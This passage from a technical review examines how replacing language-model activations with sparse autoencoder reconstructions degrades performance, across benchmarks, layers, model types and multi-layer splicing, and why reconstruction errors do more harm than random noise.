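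The most likely reason for the reversal is length. LAMBADA passages are short enough for the SAEs to work on, and on short text, splicing tends to hurt performance more in deeper layers. In Bloom's earlier measurements on OpenWebText, the loss increase grew from layer to layer until the last, where it fell slightly. Twenty sentences of a story run well past 128 tokens, and at that length the early layers break down first. Length fits the position-by-position results closely, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the two tests also differ in their text and in the kind of answer they require. If length is the reason, no layer of GPT-2 small is the safest to splice for both short and long text.

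In roughly layers 2 to 5, some passages from the Children's Book Test produced very large activation vectors, and replacing those vectors drastically reduced the probability of the correct word. It is unclear whether these passages were unusual for GPT-2 itself or only for the SAEs.

### Loss and accuracy can part ways

On LAMBADA, the loss rose about as much on the questions that the spliced model newly got wrong as on the others. Anders and Bloom sorted the questions into four groups, according to whether only the original model, only the spliced model, both or neither answered correctly. The loss increase had roughly the same distribution in every group, and so did the reconstruction error. Splicing at layer 10 and at layer 11 gave about the same average loss, but accuracy was lower at layer 11.

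Part of the reason is that the loss was averaged over the whole passage, while the answer depends on a single word at the end. Accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the other words. For some questions, splicing made the correct word less probable, but the model began to answer correctly because the wrong words that had been more probable fell further. For example, if the correct word falls from 20% to 18% while the most probable word falls from 25% to 12%, a wrong answer becomes a right one.

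The effect of splicing on individual questions looked close to random. A question harmed by splicing at one layer was not reliably harmed at others, and the correct word's probability could rise at one layer and fall at the next. On average it fell, and the decline grew with depth. Anders and Bloom also checked whether particular features were responsible by calculating, for each feature, how the correct word's probability changed on the questions where that feature was active. For nearly all features, the probability fell more often than it rose. For a small number, it rose on average, mostly because splicing helped a great deal on a few questions.

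These results come from one weak model that failed almost three quarters of the LAMBADA questions even without a spliced autoencoder. A weak model often gives several candidate words similar probabilities, so a small disturbance can easily change which one ranks first. The same disturbance should change fewer answers when a stronger model answers easier questions.

### Knowledge and common sense in Gemma 2

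*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) is mainly about fine-tuning a model to work better with an SAE in place, but it also reports MMLU and HellaSwag scores for three Gemma 2 models with one SAE and no fine-tuning. MMLU consists of exam questions from many academic subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday situation. Both offer four options, so guessing scores 25%. The last column of the table gives the drop in score as a share of the points the original model scored above 25%.

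| Model | Test | Original | Spliced | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 5.1 | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 5.8 | 13% |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 1.2 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 4.1 | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 2.9 | 8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 4.3 | 11% |

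Each score has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.5 points, so all six drops are probably real. The 27B model's 1.2-point drop on MMLU is the least certain.

Correcting for chance makes the smallest model's loss on MMLU look larger. It lost fewer points than the 9B model did, but its original score was much closer to chance, and it lost a fifth of its margin above chance.

The loss from splicing shrank as models grew on MMLU, but not on HellaSwag, where the 27B model lost more than the 9B model by either measure. With the SAE in place, the 27B model scored 61.0% on HellaSwag, about the same as the unmodified 9B model's 61.2%, so one SAE removed the whole benefit of using a model three times the size. On MMLU, the spliced 27B model stayed slightly ahead of the unmodified 9B model.

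The SAEs may also have differed in quality. Chen and colleagues say the SAEs in their comparison of model sizes had about 16,000 features, but the only SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues released for the 27B model in Gemma Scope have 131,000. The 27B model's SAE was therefore probably eight times as wide as the others, which would make the model's small drop in MMLU score less surprising. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the loss increase was greater in the larger models to begin with. If so, this is another case where the loss and a benchmark give conflicting results.

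A third test, TruthfulQA, contains questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. On its multiple-choice version, the three models' scores fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Scores fell on the other tests too, but none of the TruthfulQA drops is clearly distinguishable from noise.

### Which layer and which part of the layer

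The performance loss doesn't always increase with depth as it did in Bloom's GPT-2 small results. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream and on MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually improved up to the last layer. They suggest that the early layers hold simple local features, that layers 2 to 4 combine these in ways that are hard to separate, and that later representations are more stable. They didn't test this explanation, but the similar pattern in the residual stream and MLP outputs suggests that it reflects the model's stages of processing and not a quirk of one set of SAEs.

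Splicing in an SAE tended to reduce performance most at the attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, but in Google's Gemma models it does so at the residual stream. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and found the same pattern as in Gemma 2.

Outside the residual stream, splicing in an SAE can have little effect on a model's predictions. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from the attention and MLP blocks of Gemma-2-2B, then spliced in SAEs that others had trained on the intact model. At the attention output of layer 12, the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the SAE was only 0.006 nats. The SAE scored 0.852 on a metric that works like loss recovered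 but uses KL in place of the loss. These figures imply that replacing the whole attention output with zeros would cause a divergence of only about 0.04 nats, so even a very poor SAE there could do little harm. The transplanted SAE scored slightly higher than one trained on the compressed model, which got 0.824.

Loss recovered does not help compare places in a model. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAE designs at the middle layer of two models but avoids comparing loss recovered between places. In the residual stream, every design scored close to the maximum. At the attention output of one model, SmolLM3-3B, noise dominated the upper end of the scale. In both cases, the study relies on reconstruction error instead.

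### Width and the number of active features

An SAE with more active features per token (a higher L0) does less damage to the model's performance. Lieberum and colleagues found this in Gemma 2, and McDougall and colleagues found it in Gemma 3, where raising L0 had no significant effect on how interpretable the features were. He and colleagues compared SAEs for Qwen3 with an L0 of 80 and of 160. The SAEs with the higher L0 generally did less damage, though they explained about the same share of the variance. The additional features therefore seem to carry information that is small in magnitude but useful to later layers.

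Widening the SAE can also reduce the loss increase at a fixed L0. Lieberum and colleagues found this with SAEs trained on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, doubling the width five times from 16,000 to 524,000 features. But for attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that SAEs with 65,000 features preserved performance less consistently across layers than those with 16,000. They suspect that the wider SAEs split broad, dependable features into narrow, less consistent ones.

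By contrast, Lieberum and colleagues found that lowering the numerical precision of the model and the SAE from 32 bits to 16 had a negligible effect on the loss.

The drop in performance from splicing in an SAE means little without the SAE's L0, the average number of features active per token. Researchers can nearly always reduce the drop by allowing more active features, but this makes the explanation of each token longer.

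### What kind of text

Lieberum and colleagues also compared the loss increase on several parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. The SAEs did best on generated mathematics problems, which follow rigid formulas and may therefore be easy to reconstruct. They did worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages, probably because the SAEs' training text was mostly English.

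The Europarl result is similar to the GPT-2 result, but milder. In both, performance drops most on material that was rare in the SAE's training data. An average over mostly English text would therefore be a poor guide for a researcher studying how the model handles Finnish.

### Models that read images

A vision-language model turns an image into a series of vectors and processes them alongside the text tokens. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of one such model, LLaVA-Next 7B, at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, using 1.2 million captioned images. On average, only five SAE features were active per token.

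When Rajaram and colleagues replaced only the activations at image tokens, accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell slightly. When they replaced the activations at all tokens, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. Yet on captions, the same SAEs had a loss-recovered score that Rajaram and colleagues call fairly competitive with work on text-only models.

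Rajaram and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data. The SAEs were trained on captions and simple instructions but tested on complex multiple-choice questions. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the results on long passages and on Europarl. But the SAEs had only five active features per token, while 50 to 160 are common in SAEs for language models of this size. Five may be too few for a detailed question whatever the training data. Testing an SAE with the same training but more active features per token would show which explanation is right.

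They take the small loss in performance at image tokens as a sign that the SAEs capture visual features well, but another of their experiments weakens this conclusion. When they set the activations of all image tokens to zero at each layer in turn, the effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions was negligible after layer 12. They argue that the model has already moved the information from the image to the text tokens by then. Three of the five SAEs are at later layers, where a bad reconstruction of the image tokens might reduce performance just as little as a good one, because the model hardly uses these tokens any more. The small loss is therefore informative only for the SAEs at layers 8 and 12.

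### Models that fill in masked text

Diffusion language models start from a text in which many or all tokens are masked and fill in the gaps over multiple steps, using the context on both sides. Their loss is the prediction error on the masked tokens. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and for two ordinary left-to-right models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The SAEs each had about 16,000 features and worked on the residual stream at six layers, from near the input to near the output.

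In early layers of the diffusion models, splicing in a very sparse SAE lowered the loss. This effect was absent or much weaker in the ordinary models, where splicing raised the loss as usual. With more active features, the change in loss shrank towards zero. In the deep layers of LLaDA-8B, SAEs that were too sparse did more harm.

A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so the improvement isn't evidence of an accurate SAE. Wang and colleagues also don't establish that the SAE removed noise that had been hindering the model. The improvement was largest for the SAEs with the fewest features to work with and shrank as they got more, so it looks like a side effect of leaving something out. A KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions would show how much the predictions changed, but Wang and colleagues report only the loss and the variance explained.

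*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applies SAEs to a masked-prediction transformer trained on patients' disease histories instead of ordinary language. The model has 2.2 million parameters and a vocabulary of 1,133 tokens. SAEs on two of its layers explained more than 99.7% of the variance with about 15 and 21 active features per token. After splicing, the model's top prediction stayed the same at 98.6% of positions for one layer and 98.1% for the other. Those positions include dates of birth and boundary markers as well as medical events, so agreement on diagnoses alone could be lower. Even so, splicing in one SAE seems to reduce performance very little in a small model with a narrow subject.

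### Chat models and long answers

Most people use language models that have been trained further for chat, but many SAEs are trained on the base models. To test whether this matters, Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies, then compared the base model's SAEs on those replies with SAEs trained on the chat model at the same layers. The base model's SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat model's SAEs did, though they explained somewhat less of the variance. They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already had, and that it may also add some new features that account for variance but have little effect on the next token.

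This may not hold in the last layers. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the chat version of Dream-7B. From layer 1 to layer 23, SAEs from the base model and from the chat model had nearly the same effect. At layer 27, the deepest they tried, the base model's SAE raised the loss on the chat model's own replies much more than the chat model's SAE did. Lieberum and colleagues tested no deeper than layer 31 of 42, so the two results are compatible.

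Newer SAE releases include SAEs for chat models, but their evaluations mostly use text other than chats. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 on those models' replies to real users' prompts, but unless they note otherwise, they measured loss on text like the models' pretraining data. Similarly, He and colleagues trained SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3 but tested them on educational web pages.

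Even a loss measured on a model's own replies doesn't show how a spliced model performs when it writes its own answer and has to continue from its mistakes. In the test by Lieberum and colleagues, the unmodified model wrote each reply, and the spliced model only had to predict each next token. If the spliced model would have chosen a bad token, the test counted the error once and continued from the original token.

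Suppose that splicing causes an average of one error every 2,000 tokens that ruins the answer, and that the model never corrects it. Multiple-choice scores would barely change, because each answer takes only a token or so. A 2,000-token answer would have only a 37% chance of avoiding such an error, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would have less than a 1% chance. Real models sometimes correct themselves, and many changes of wording are harmless, so performance could fall much more slowly with length. It could also fall faster, because an odd sentence in the context may push the next activations further from what the SAE learned to reconstruct.

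The existing measurements provide little evidence about which is closer to the truth. The replies in Wang and colleagues' test were 30 tokens long. Chen and colleagues had the spliced Gemma 2 models write short answers to the TruthfulQA questions, and scored them by whether the wording was closer to a correct reference answer than to an incorrect one. By one such measure, the 9B model fell from 43.8% to 40.9%, and the other two models fell by half a point or less. All of these drops were within the range of noise. None of these studies measured how often a spliced model still reaches the right answer after thousands of tokens of its own reasoning, which is how the strongest current models solve hard problems.

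## Why do reconstruction errors hurt more than random errors of the same size?

The damage from splicing in a reconstruction depends on the error's direction as well as its length. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Wes Gurnee (2024) found that moving GPT-2 small's activations the same distance in random directions changed the model's predictions much less than the SAE reconstructions did. Later experiments showed that most of this gap arises because many random directions barely affect the model. Noise that resembles real activations does about as much damage as the SAE's errors.

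### The comparison with random errors

Gurnee used Bloom's residual-stream SAEs and two million tokens of text, in passages of 128 tokens, so no passage was longer than those in the SAEs' training data. For each activation $\mathbf{x}$ with reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, Gurnee generated a random point at the same distance from $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{rand}} = \mathbf{x} + d\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad d = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2$$

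Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point in any direction, which makes the noise isotropic. The random point and the reconstruction have the same squared error as approximations of $\mathbf{x}$. Gurnee ran the model with each in place of $\mathbf{x}$, at every token and one layer at a time, and calculated the KL divergence from the original predictions.

The average KL was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstructions as for the random points, depending on the layer. The average loss increase was 2 to 4 times as high. The whole distribution of KL values shifted upwards, so a few tokens with very high KL can't explain the gap.

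For SAEs trained on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, so in at least one layer the SAE's reconstructions did slightly less harm than random errors of the same size. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there, since replacing one block's output is a milder change than replacing the whole residual stream. A milder change would explain lower KL values, but it is less clear why it would lower the ratio, because the random points replace the same output.

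In a comment on Gurnee's post, Logan Riggs reported a partial replication with mixed results. Riggs tested the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, using noise that matched the angle of the SAE's error instead of its distance. At GPT-2's first attention output, random noise caused a very large KL divergence, contrary to Gurnee's result. Riggs suspected that both results were correct, because that output is unusually fragile and the noise in the replication was large. If so, SAE errors might do less harm than random noise when the errors are large and more harm when they are small.

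### Shrinkage and accumulated errors

The L1 penalty shrinks feature activations, so one suspect was the reduced length of the reconstructions. Gurnee tested this with several other replacements.

| Replacement for the activation | What it shares with the SAE reconstruction | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | Everything | High |
| Reconstruction stretched to the original length | Direction | Slightly higher |
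| Random point | Distance from the original | Much lower, but not negligible |
| Random vector | Angle to the original | About the same as for the random point |
| Original activation, shortened | Length | Almost zero |

The last row shows that shortening the activation does almost no harm on its own. This makes sense for GPT-2, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block processes it. Stretching the reconstruction to the length of the original activation didn't help. If a reconstruction omits a part of the activation at right angles to the rest, it will be shorter than the original, and stretching it only moves it further from the original.

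These controls rule out uniform shrinkage, but not shrinkage that affects some features more than others. In the worked example at the start, the L1 penalty reduced two feature activations from 5 and 2 to 4 and 1. The stronger feature lost a fifth of its value and the weaker one lost half, so the reconstruction also points in the wrong direction. Stretching the reconstruction to the original length would reduce the squared error from 2 to about 0.53, but changing its length can't remove the rest. A better test would rescale each feature separately.

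Another possible explanation is that the SAE's errors add up across tokens. Random errors at different tokens are independent and may partly cancel out when attention combines them, but an SAE might make the same mistake throughout a passage, for example by always dropping the feature for its topic. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation only at token 32 and measured the KL there and at the tokens after it, averaged over 16,000 passages. All the KL values fell, but at token 32 the SAE's was still more than twice that of the random points. The same was true at token 33, except at layer 11. Accumulation may add to the total damage, but it doesn't explain the whole gap.

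### Many ordinary errors and some very bad ones

An average ratio of 2 or 4 could mean that every reconstruction is somewhat worse than random, or that some are much worse and the rest are about as bad as random. To find out which, Gurnee took individual tokens at position 48 in different passages and, for each one, drew 500 random points as far from the original layer 6 activation as the SAE's reconstruction was. Many reconstructions had a KL close to the average of their 500 random points, but many others had a much higher KL.

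Gurnee found no clear rule for which tokens would have large gaps. Larger errors produced larger gaps, but the best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers, so some tokens in context seem to be consistently hard for SAEs. A token's frequency had no correlation with its gap, although the list of tokens with the largest average gaps looked full of rare words. Averages over a few occurrences are noisy, so rare tokens tend to appear at both ends of such a list.

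This consistency between layers is compatible with the erratic effects Anders and Bloom saw on individual LAMBADA questions. They tracked only the correct word's probability, which can rise at one layer and fall at another even if the KL is high at both.

### Missing features

Given the controls, the direction of the error is the likely cause. One explanation is that an SAE omits some features completely, while random noise disturbs all of them slightly. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, a random error of length 1 typically has a component of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.04, along any given feature's direction. An error consisting of one missing feature with an activation of 1 has a component of 1 along that feature's direction. Many tiny disturbances might affect later layers less than the loss of a whole feature.

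Gurnee suggested that the L1 penalty encourages SAEs to omit information that would take many active features to represent fully. Some of this information is present at every token. For example, the vectors that encode position in GPT-2 small span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE needs about 20 active features to record a token's position. Groups of related features raise the same problem. A text about Central Park might activate features for the park, the city, the state and the country, and an SAE with few active features may have to leave some of them out. The model might predict better from a rough version of all of them than from an exact version of a few.

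SAEs omit some features. Larger SAEs contain features that smaller ones lack altogether, as well as finer versions of features that both have. However, this doesn't show that omission is why reconstruction errors hurt more than random errors of the same size, since the random noise may also have been an unfairly weak comparison.

### Noise that resembles real activations

Gurnee also raised the possibility that the SAE's errors may fall mostly in the dimensions that affect the model's output, whereas isotropic noise is spread evenly over all dimensions. For example, if activations have 1,000 dimensions, but nearly all of them lie in a 500-dimensional part of the space and the rest has little effect on the output, then half of the noise's squared length falls where it has little effect.

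A rough calculation shows how uneven the space would have to be. For small errors, KL grows approximately with the square of the error's length. If only $k$ of $n$ dimensions matter, all equally, and the whole SAE error lies within them, then

$$\frac{\text{KL from the SAE error}}{\text{KL from isotropic noise}} \approx \frac{n}{k}$$

The example above would produce a ratio of 2. Gurnee's ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would require the model to use 45% to 22% of its 768 dimensions, or about 350 to 170. This is plausible, since activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Delisle and Tan separate a single dominant direction when they measure reconstruction error. If that direction held 90% of the variance and the SAE reproduced it perfectly, the unexplained share of variance in the other directions would be ten times the overall share.

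*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) gives direct evidence that isotropic noise has a weak effect. Heimersheim and Mendel generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so the noise varied most in the directions where real activations vary most. Moving GPT-2 small's activations towards these points changed its predictions much more than isotropic noise did. But moving an activation towards another point also removes some of the original activation, and losing that information is harmful in itself. The comparison therefore overstated the harm from the covariance-matched noise.

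In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated Gurnee's test without this flaw, using the same amount of text. They took the difference between two random activations, neither of them the one being replaced, and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. In one version, both activations came from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. In the other, both were real activations from unrelated text.

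Lee and Heimersheim first confirmed that SAE reconstructions do much more harm than isotropic noise. Most of the gap disappeared with either kind of matched noise. At layer 6, SAEs with various numbers of active features had nearly the same average KL as the covariance-matched noise. At other layers, the SAEs' KL was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, according to the forum version of the study. They did not explain the differences between layers.

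The uneven shape of activation space is therefore the best-supported explanation of Gurnee's ratios, at least on average and in GPT-2 small. "Pathological" was too strong a word for the errors, but they are no less harmful. Adding the difference between two real activations to a third inserts content from one unrelated text and subtracts content from another. An SAE error that does as much harm probably contains a lot of information that the model uses.

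The matched noise is not a perfect control either. An SAE probably reconstructs the highest-variance directions best, so its errors should have a different covariance from the activations. A stricter test would be to take the SAE's error on an unrelated token, scale it to the length of the current token's error, and add it to the current activation. If the current token's own error still did more harm, the cause would have to be specific to that token, not just the overall distribution of SAE errors.

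Reconstruction errors can also do less harm than random noise of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim found that SAEs trained directly on the model's output made larger reconstruction errors than ordinary SAEs but changed the model's predictions less.

### Could the gap be a good sign?

In the discussion below Gurnee's post, one reader argued that the gap might show that SAEs work. In superposition, each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of many others, so later layers need to filter out these disturbances, for example by treating any reading below a threshold as zero. A random error changes every reading a little, and the filter removes most of the changes. But an SAE that has learned the model's true feature directions will make its errors along those directions, by giving a feature too much or too little activation. These errors are concentrated in a few readings, so they can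 pass the threshold and change what the model computes.

The reader was unsure about the argument, which describes an SAE with perfect feature directions and imperfect activations. Real SAEs get both partly wrong. Gurnee replied that the explanation was too simple, because it predicts that the SAE's KL is always far above the random points' KL and that the random points differ little from one another. In the test with 500 draws, many reconstructions were close to the random average. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, but a weaker version could still be true, since some features may matter a lot for the next token and others hardly at all.

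There is some evidence that models filter out small errors. Heimersheim and Mendel found that turning a real GPT-2 activation towards a random one hardly changed the predictions until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau around artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution. The plateau fits the filtering idea, though Heimersheim warned that it may only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unusual inputs.

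The argument also requires models to be more sensitive to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by turning early activations in a given direction until the effect on a late layer passed a threshold. They did so for pairs of directions and for mixtures of each pair, and summarised the results with an exponent $p$. If $p$ is 2, a mixture has the same effect as a single direction, once one allows for how sensitive the model is to each. If $p$ is above 2, the model responds more to the single directions. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be larger by a factor of

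$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

to have the same effect.

For frequently active SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured an average $p$ of 2.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.14 to 2.47. Random directions averaged 2.03, and differences between randomly paired real activations, which have a realistic covariance but no common meaning, averaged 2.05. SAE features therefore seem to have a special status in the model. The effect is small for two directions, since an exponent of 2.28 means that an even mixture has to be only 4% larger than a perturbation along one direction to have the same effect. The experiment only tested pairs, but if the same rule held for an even mixture of 1,000 equally sensitive directions at right angles to one another, the mixture would have to be about 50% larger, enough to explain a substantial gap.

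Other results make it harder to read the gap as a success for SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim found that a change along an SAE feature always had more effect than isotropic noise, but whether it had more effect than matched noise depended on the type of SAE and its L0. *Finding features in transformers*, a forum post from March 2026, compared SAE features with the differences between average activations on contrasting texts, such as English and Mandarin ones. The models responded strongly to changes along these difference directions, while changes along SAE features, like random changes, had to be much larger to get a similar response. This is compatible with a $p$ above 2, because $p$ measures how a direction compares with its mixtures, not how sensitive the model is to it overall.

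The gap in harm between reconstruction errors and random errors can't by itself distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. Both would make errors in the part of the space that the model uses, which is enough to do more harm than isotropic noise. A more direct test of the reader's idea would be to slightly change the activations of an SAE's active features and check whether this does more harm than a random change of the same size.

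### What the error contains

Another approach is to study the errors themselves. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an SAE's error one could predict from the original activation with a single matrix. They fitted the matrix $B$ that makes $B\mathbf{x}$ as close as possible to the error, and split the error into two parts:

$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \underbrace{B\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} - B\mathbf{x})}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

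The formula leaves out a constant offset. Engels and colleagues fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested it on another 97,000, so memorisation could not explain a good result.

The worked example with two active directions shows how linear and nonlinear error can arise. With K = 1, the TopK SAE kept feature 1 and omitted feature 2, so the error was exactly the part of the activation along feature 2. If the SAE omitted feature 2 at every token, one matrix could predict all of its errors, and they would be entirely linear. But at a token where feature 2 is stronger, the SAE keeps feature 2 and omits feature 1. No single matrix can predict both errors perfectly, so limiting the number of active features can produce nonlinear error.

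In real SAEs, the matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, typically about half. This implies that SAEs consistently fail to learn some large parts of the activation space. Shrinkage does not explain this result, because if the matrix were only restoring lost length, the error it predicted would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was around 0.5.

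The size of the error was even easier to predict. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger and smaller SAEs also had their largest errors at mostly the same tokens. Gurnee had found a similar consistency across layers of GPT-2 small, which suggests that certain contexts are difficult for SAEs in general.

### How the two parts change as SAEs grow

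Engels and colleagues found that the linear error was smaller in wider SAEs with about the same L0, as one would expect if this error contains features that a larger SAE has room to learn. The nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as width increased in the middle layers of both Gemma models. It fell slightly with width at some other layers, although there were few SAEs to check this with. Allowing more active features per token reduced the nonlinear error.

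If the nonlinear error stays constant, widening an SAE without using more features per token can't bring its total error below that level. Engels and colleagues extrapolated their results to much larger SAEs and expected some linear error to remain as well. The extrapolation could fail, but if it holds, a loss increase might persist however large the SAE becomes.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that much of the linear error consists of features the SAE lacked the capacity to represent. It applied the same analysis to SAEs trained only on clinical text, again for Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs had smaller errors than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a smaller share of their error was linear.

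Nonlinear error doesn't seem to come mainly from the encoder choosing active features poorly. Engels and colleagues kept the decoders of several SAEs but replaced their encoders with a slower search for a better combination of the same number of features. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Researchers tested whether the nonlinear error contains features of its own by splitting one SAE's error into linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size and training a new SAE on each. The new SAE left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. The features from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer features still to learn, but they are modest, and the new SAE still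 explained 41% of the nonlinear part's variance.

### How much each part adds to the loss

Engels and colleagues then added back one part of the error at a time to the reconstruction and spliced the result into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Adding back each part reduced the loss increase roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear error may have mattered slightly more than its size would suggest. So when the two parts are equally large, each causes very roughly half of the loss increase.

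So neither part of the error is so harmful that it could explain Gurnee's gap. This fits the matched-noise results, where the errors as a whole were about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size. It also means that the nonlinear error is not harmless noise.

It is still uncertain what information the nonlinear error contains. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a forum post with preliminary results, proposes that some of the error consists of unfinished computation. It examines how Gemma 2 2B predicts the verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". A feature for a plural subject appears at layer 18, and the error terms in several earlier layers also affect the prediction. The model may build the feature gradually over those layers, and an SAE might detect it only once it is complete. The post describes this explanation as fairly speculative, and its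 authors did not fully agree on it.

Engels and colleagues tried to predict the SAE error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B linearly from the SAE reconstructions of neighbouring parts of the model that feed into that layer. They could predict only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the whole error. Most of the error must therefore come from something that the earlier reconstructions also miss, or that a linear prediction can't recover from them.

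## What happens when several layers are replaced at once?

Splicing in a single SAE tests how well its features can replace the activations at one layer. Explaining how a model reaches an answer requires features at many layers and the connections between them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activated later features for their first letters, which raised the probability of the right token. An explanation like this is complete only if the features at each layer carry the information the next layers need, so the strictest test is to replace many layers in the same run.

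Replacing several layers at once could do either more damage or less than the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone. An SAE at a later layer receives activations that an earlier SAE has already distorted. Those activations lack the information the earlier SAE dropped, and because the later SAE learned only from undistorted activations, it may also add a larger error than usual. But if both SAEs would drop the same information, the second omission does no further damage.

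### An early SAE makes later ones worse

Anders and Bloom tested this in GPT-2 small. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and passed the activations at each later layer through that layer's SAE. They compared each later SAE's error with its error when no activations were replaced. They used only the first 100 tokens of each passage, so the SAEs' failure on long passages did not affect the results.

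When Anders and Bloom replaced an early layer, the later SAEs usually used more features (a higher L0) and still had higher reconstruction error, as they had on passages beyond their training length. The layer 9 SAE got much worse whichever earlier layer they replaced, and the layer 3 SAE degraded most when they replaced layer 2. They speculated that layer 9 performs some essential function that all the earlier SAEs fail to capture, but they did not feel they understood these results well.

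The error in this test measures how far the later SAE's reconstruction is from the distorted activation it receives, not from the original one. An increase therefore shows that the SAE reconstructs distorted input less accurately, which adds to the distortion from earlier SAEs.

### Seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B

Anders and Bloom never put the second reconstruction back into the model. Chen and colleagues did so with up to 15 SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE had 131,072 features, of which 50 were active per token. These are the losses before any fine-tuning:

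| SAEs | Layers | Loss (nats) | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | above 2.45 | below 8.6% |
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 2.9% |
| 7 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 7.83 | 0.04% |

For comparison, a unigram model predicts each token from its overall frequency, ignoring the context. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If their frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the tenth most common token is a tenth as frequent as the most common one, a unigram model has a loss of about 8.1 nats. Real text fits this law only roughly, but with seven SAEs inserted, an eight-billion-parameter model seems to predict little better than a unigram model.

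Chen and colleagues also write that five SAEs lead to a loss of almost 10 nats, worse than a unigram model. This is hard to reconcile with the loss of 7.83 nats for seven SAEs. Both could be correct, since the two sets cover different layers, but the five-SAE figure may belong to one of the larger sets they tested, with ten or fifteen SAEs. The losses for three and seven SAEs are safer to use.

If the unmodified model has a loss of about 2 nats, each SAE adds an average of 0.5 nats in the set of three and 0.8 in the set of seven. The average may be higher in the larger set because errors compound, or because that set also includes earlier layers, which may raise the loss more when replaced.

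### Do the losses add up?

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measure the interaction between layers directly. They call it overinteraction, and define it for a set of layers $S$ as

$$\text{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

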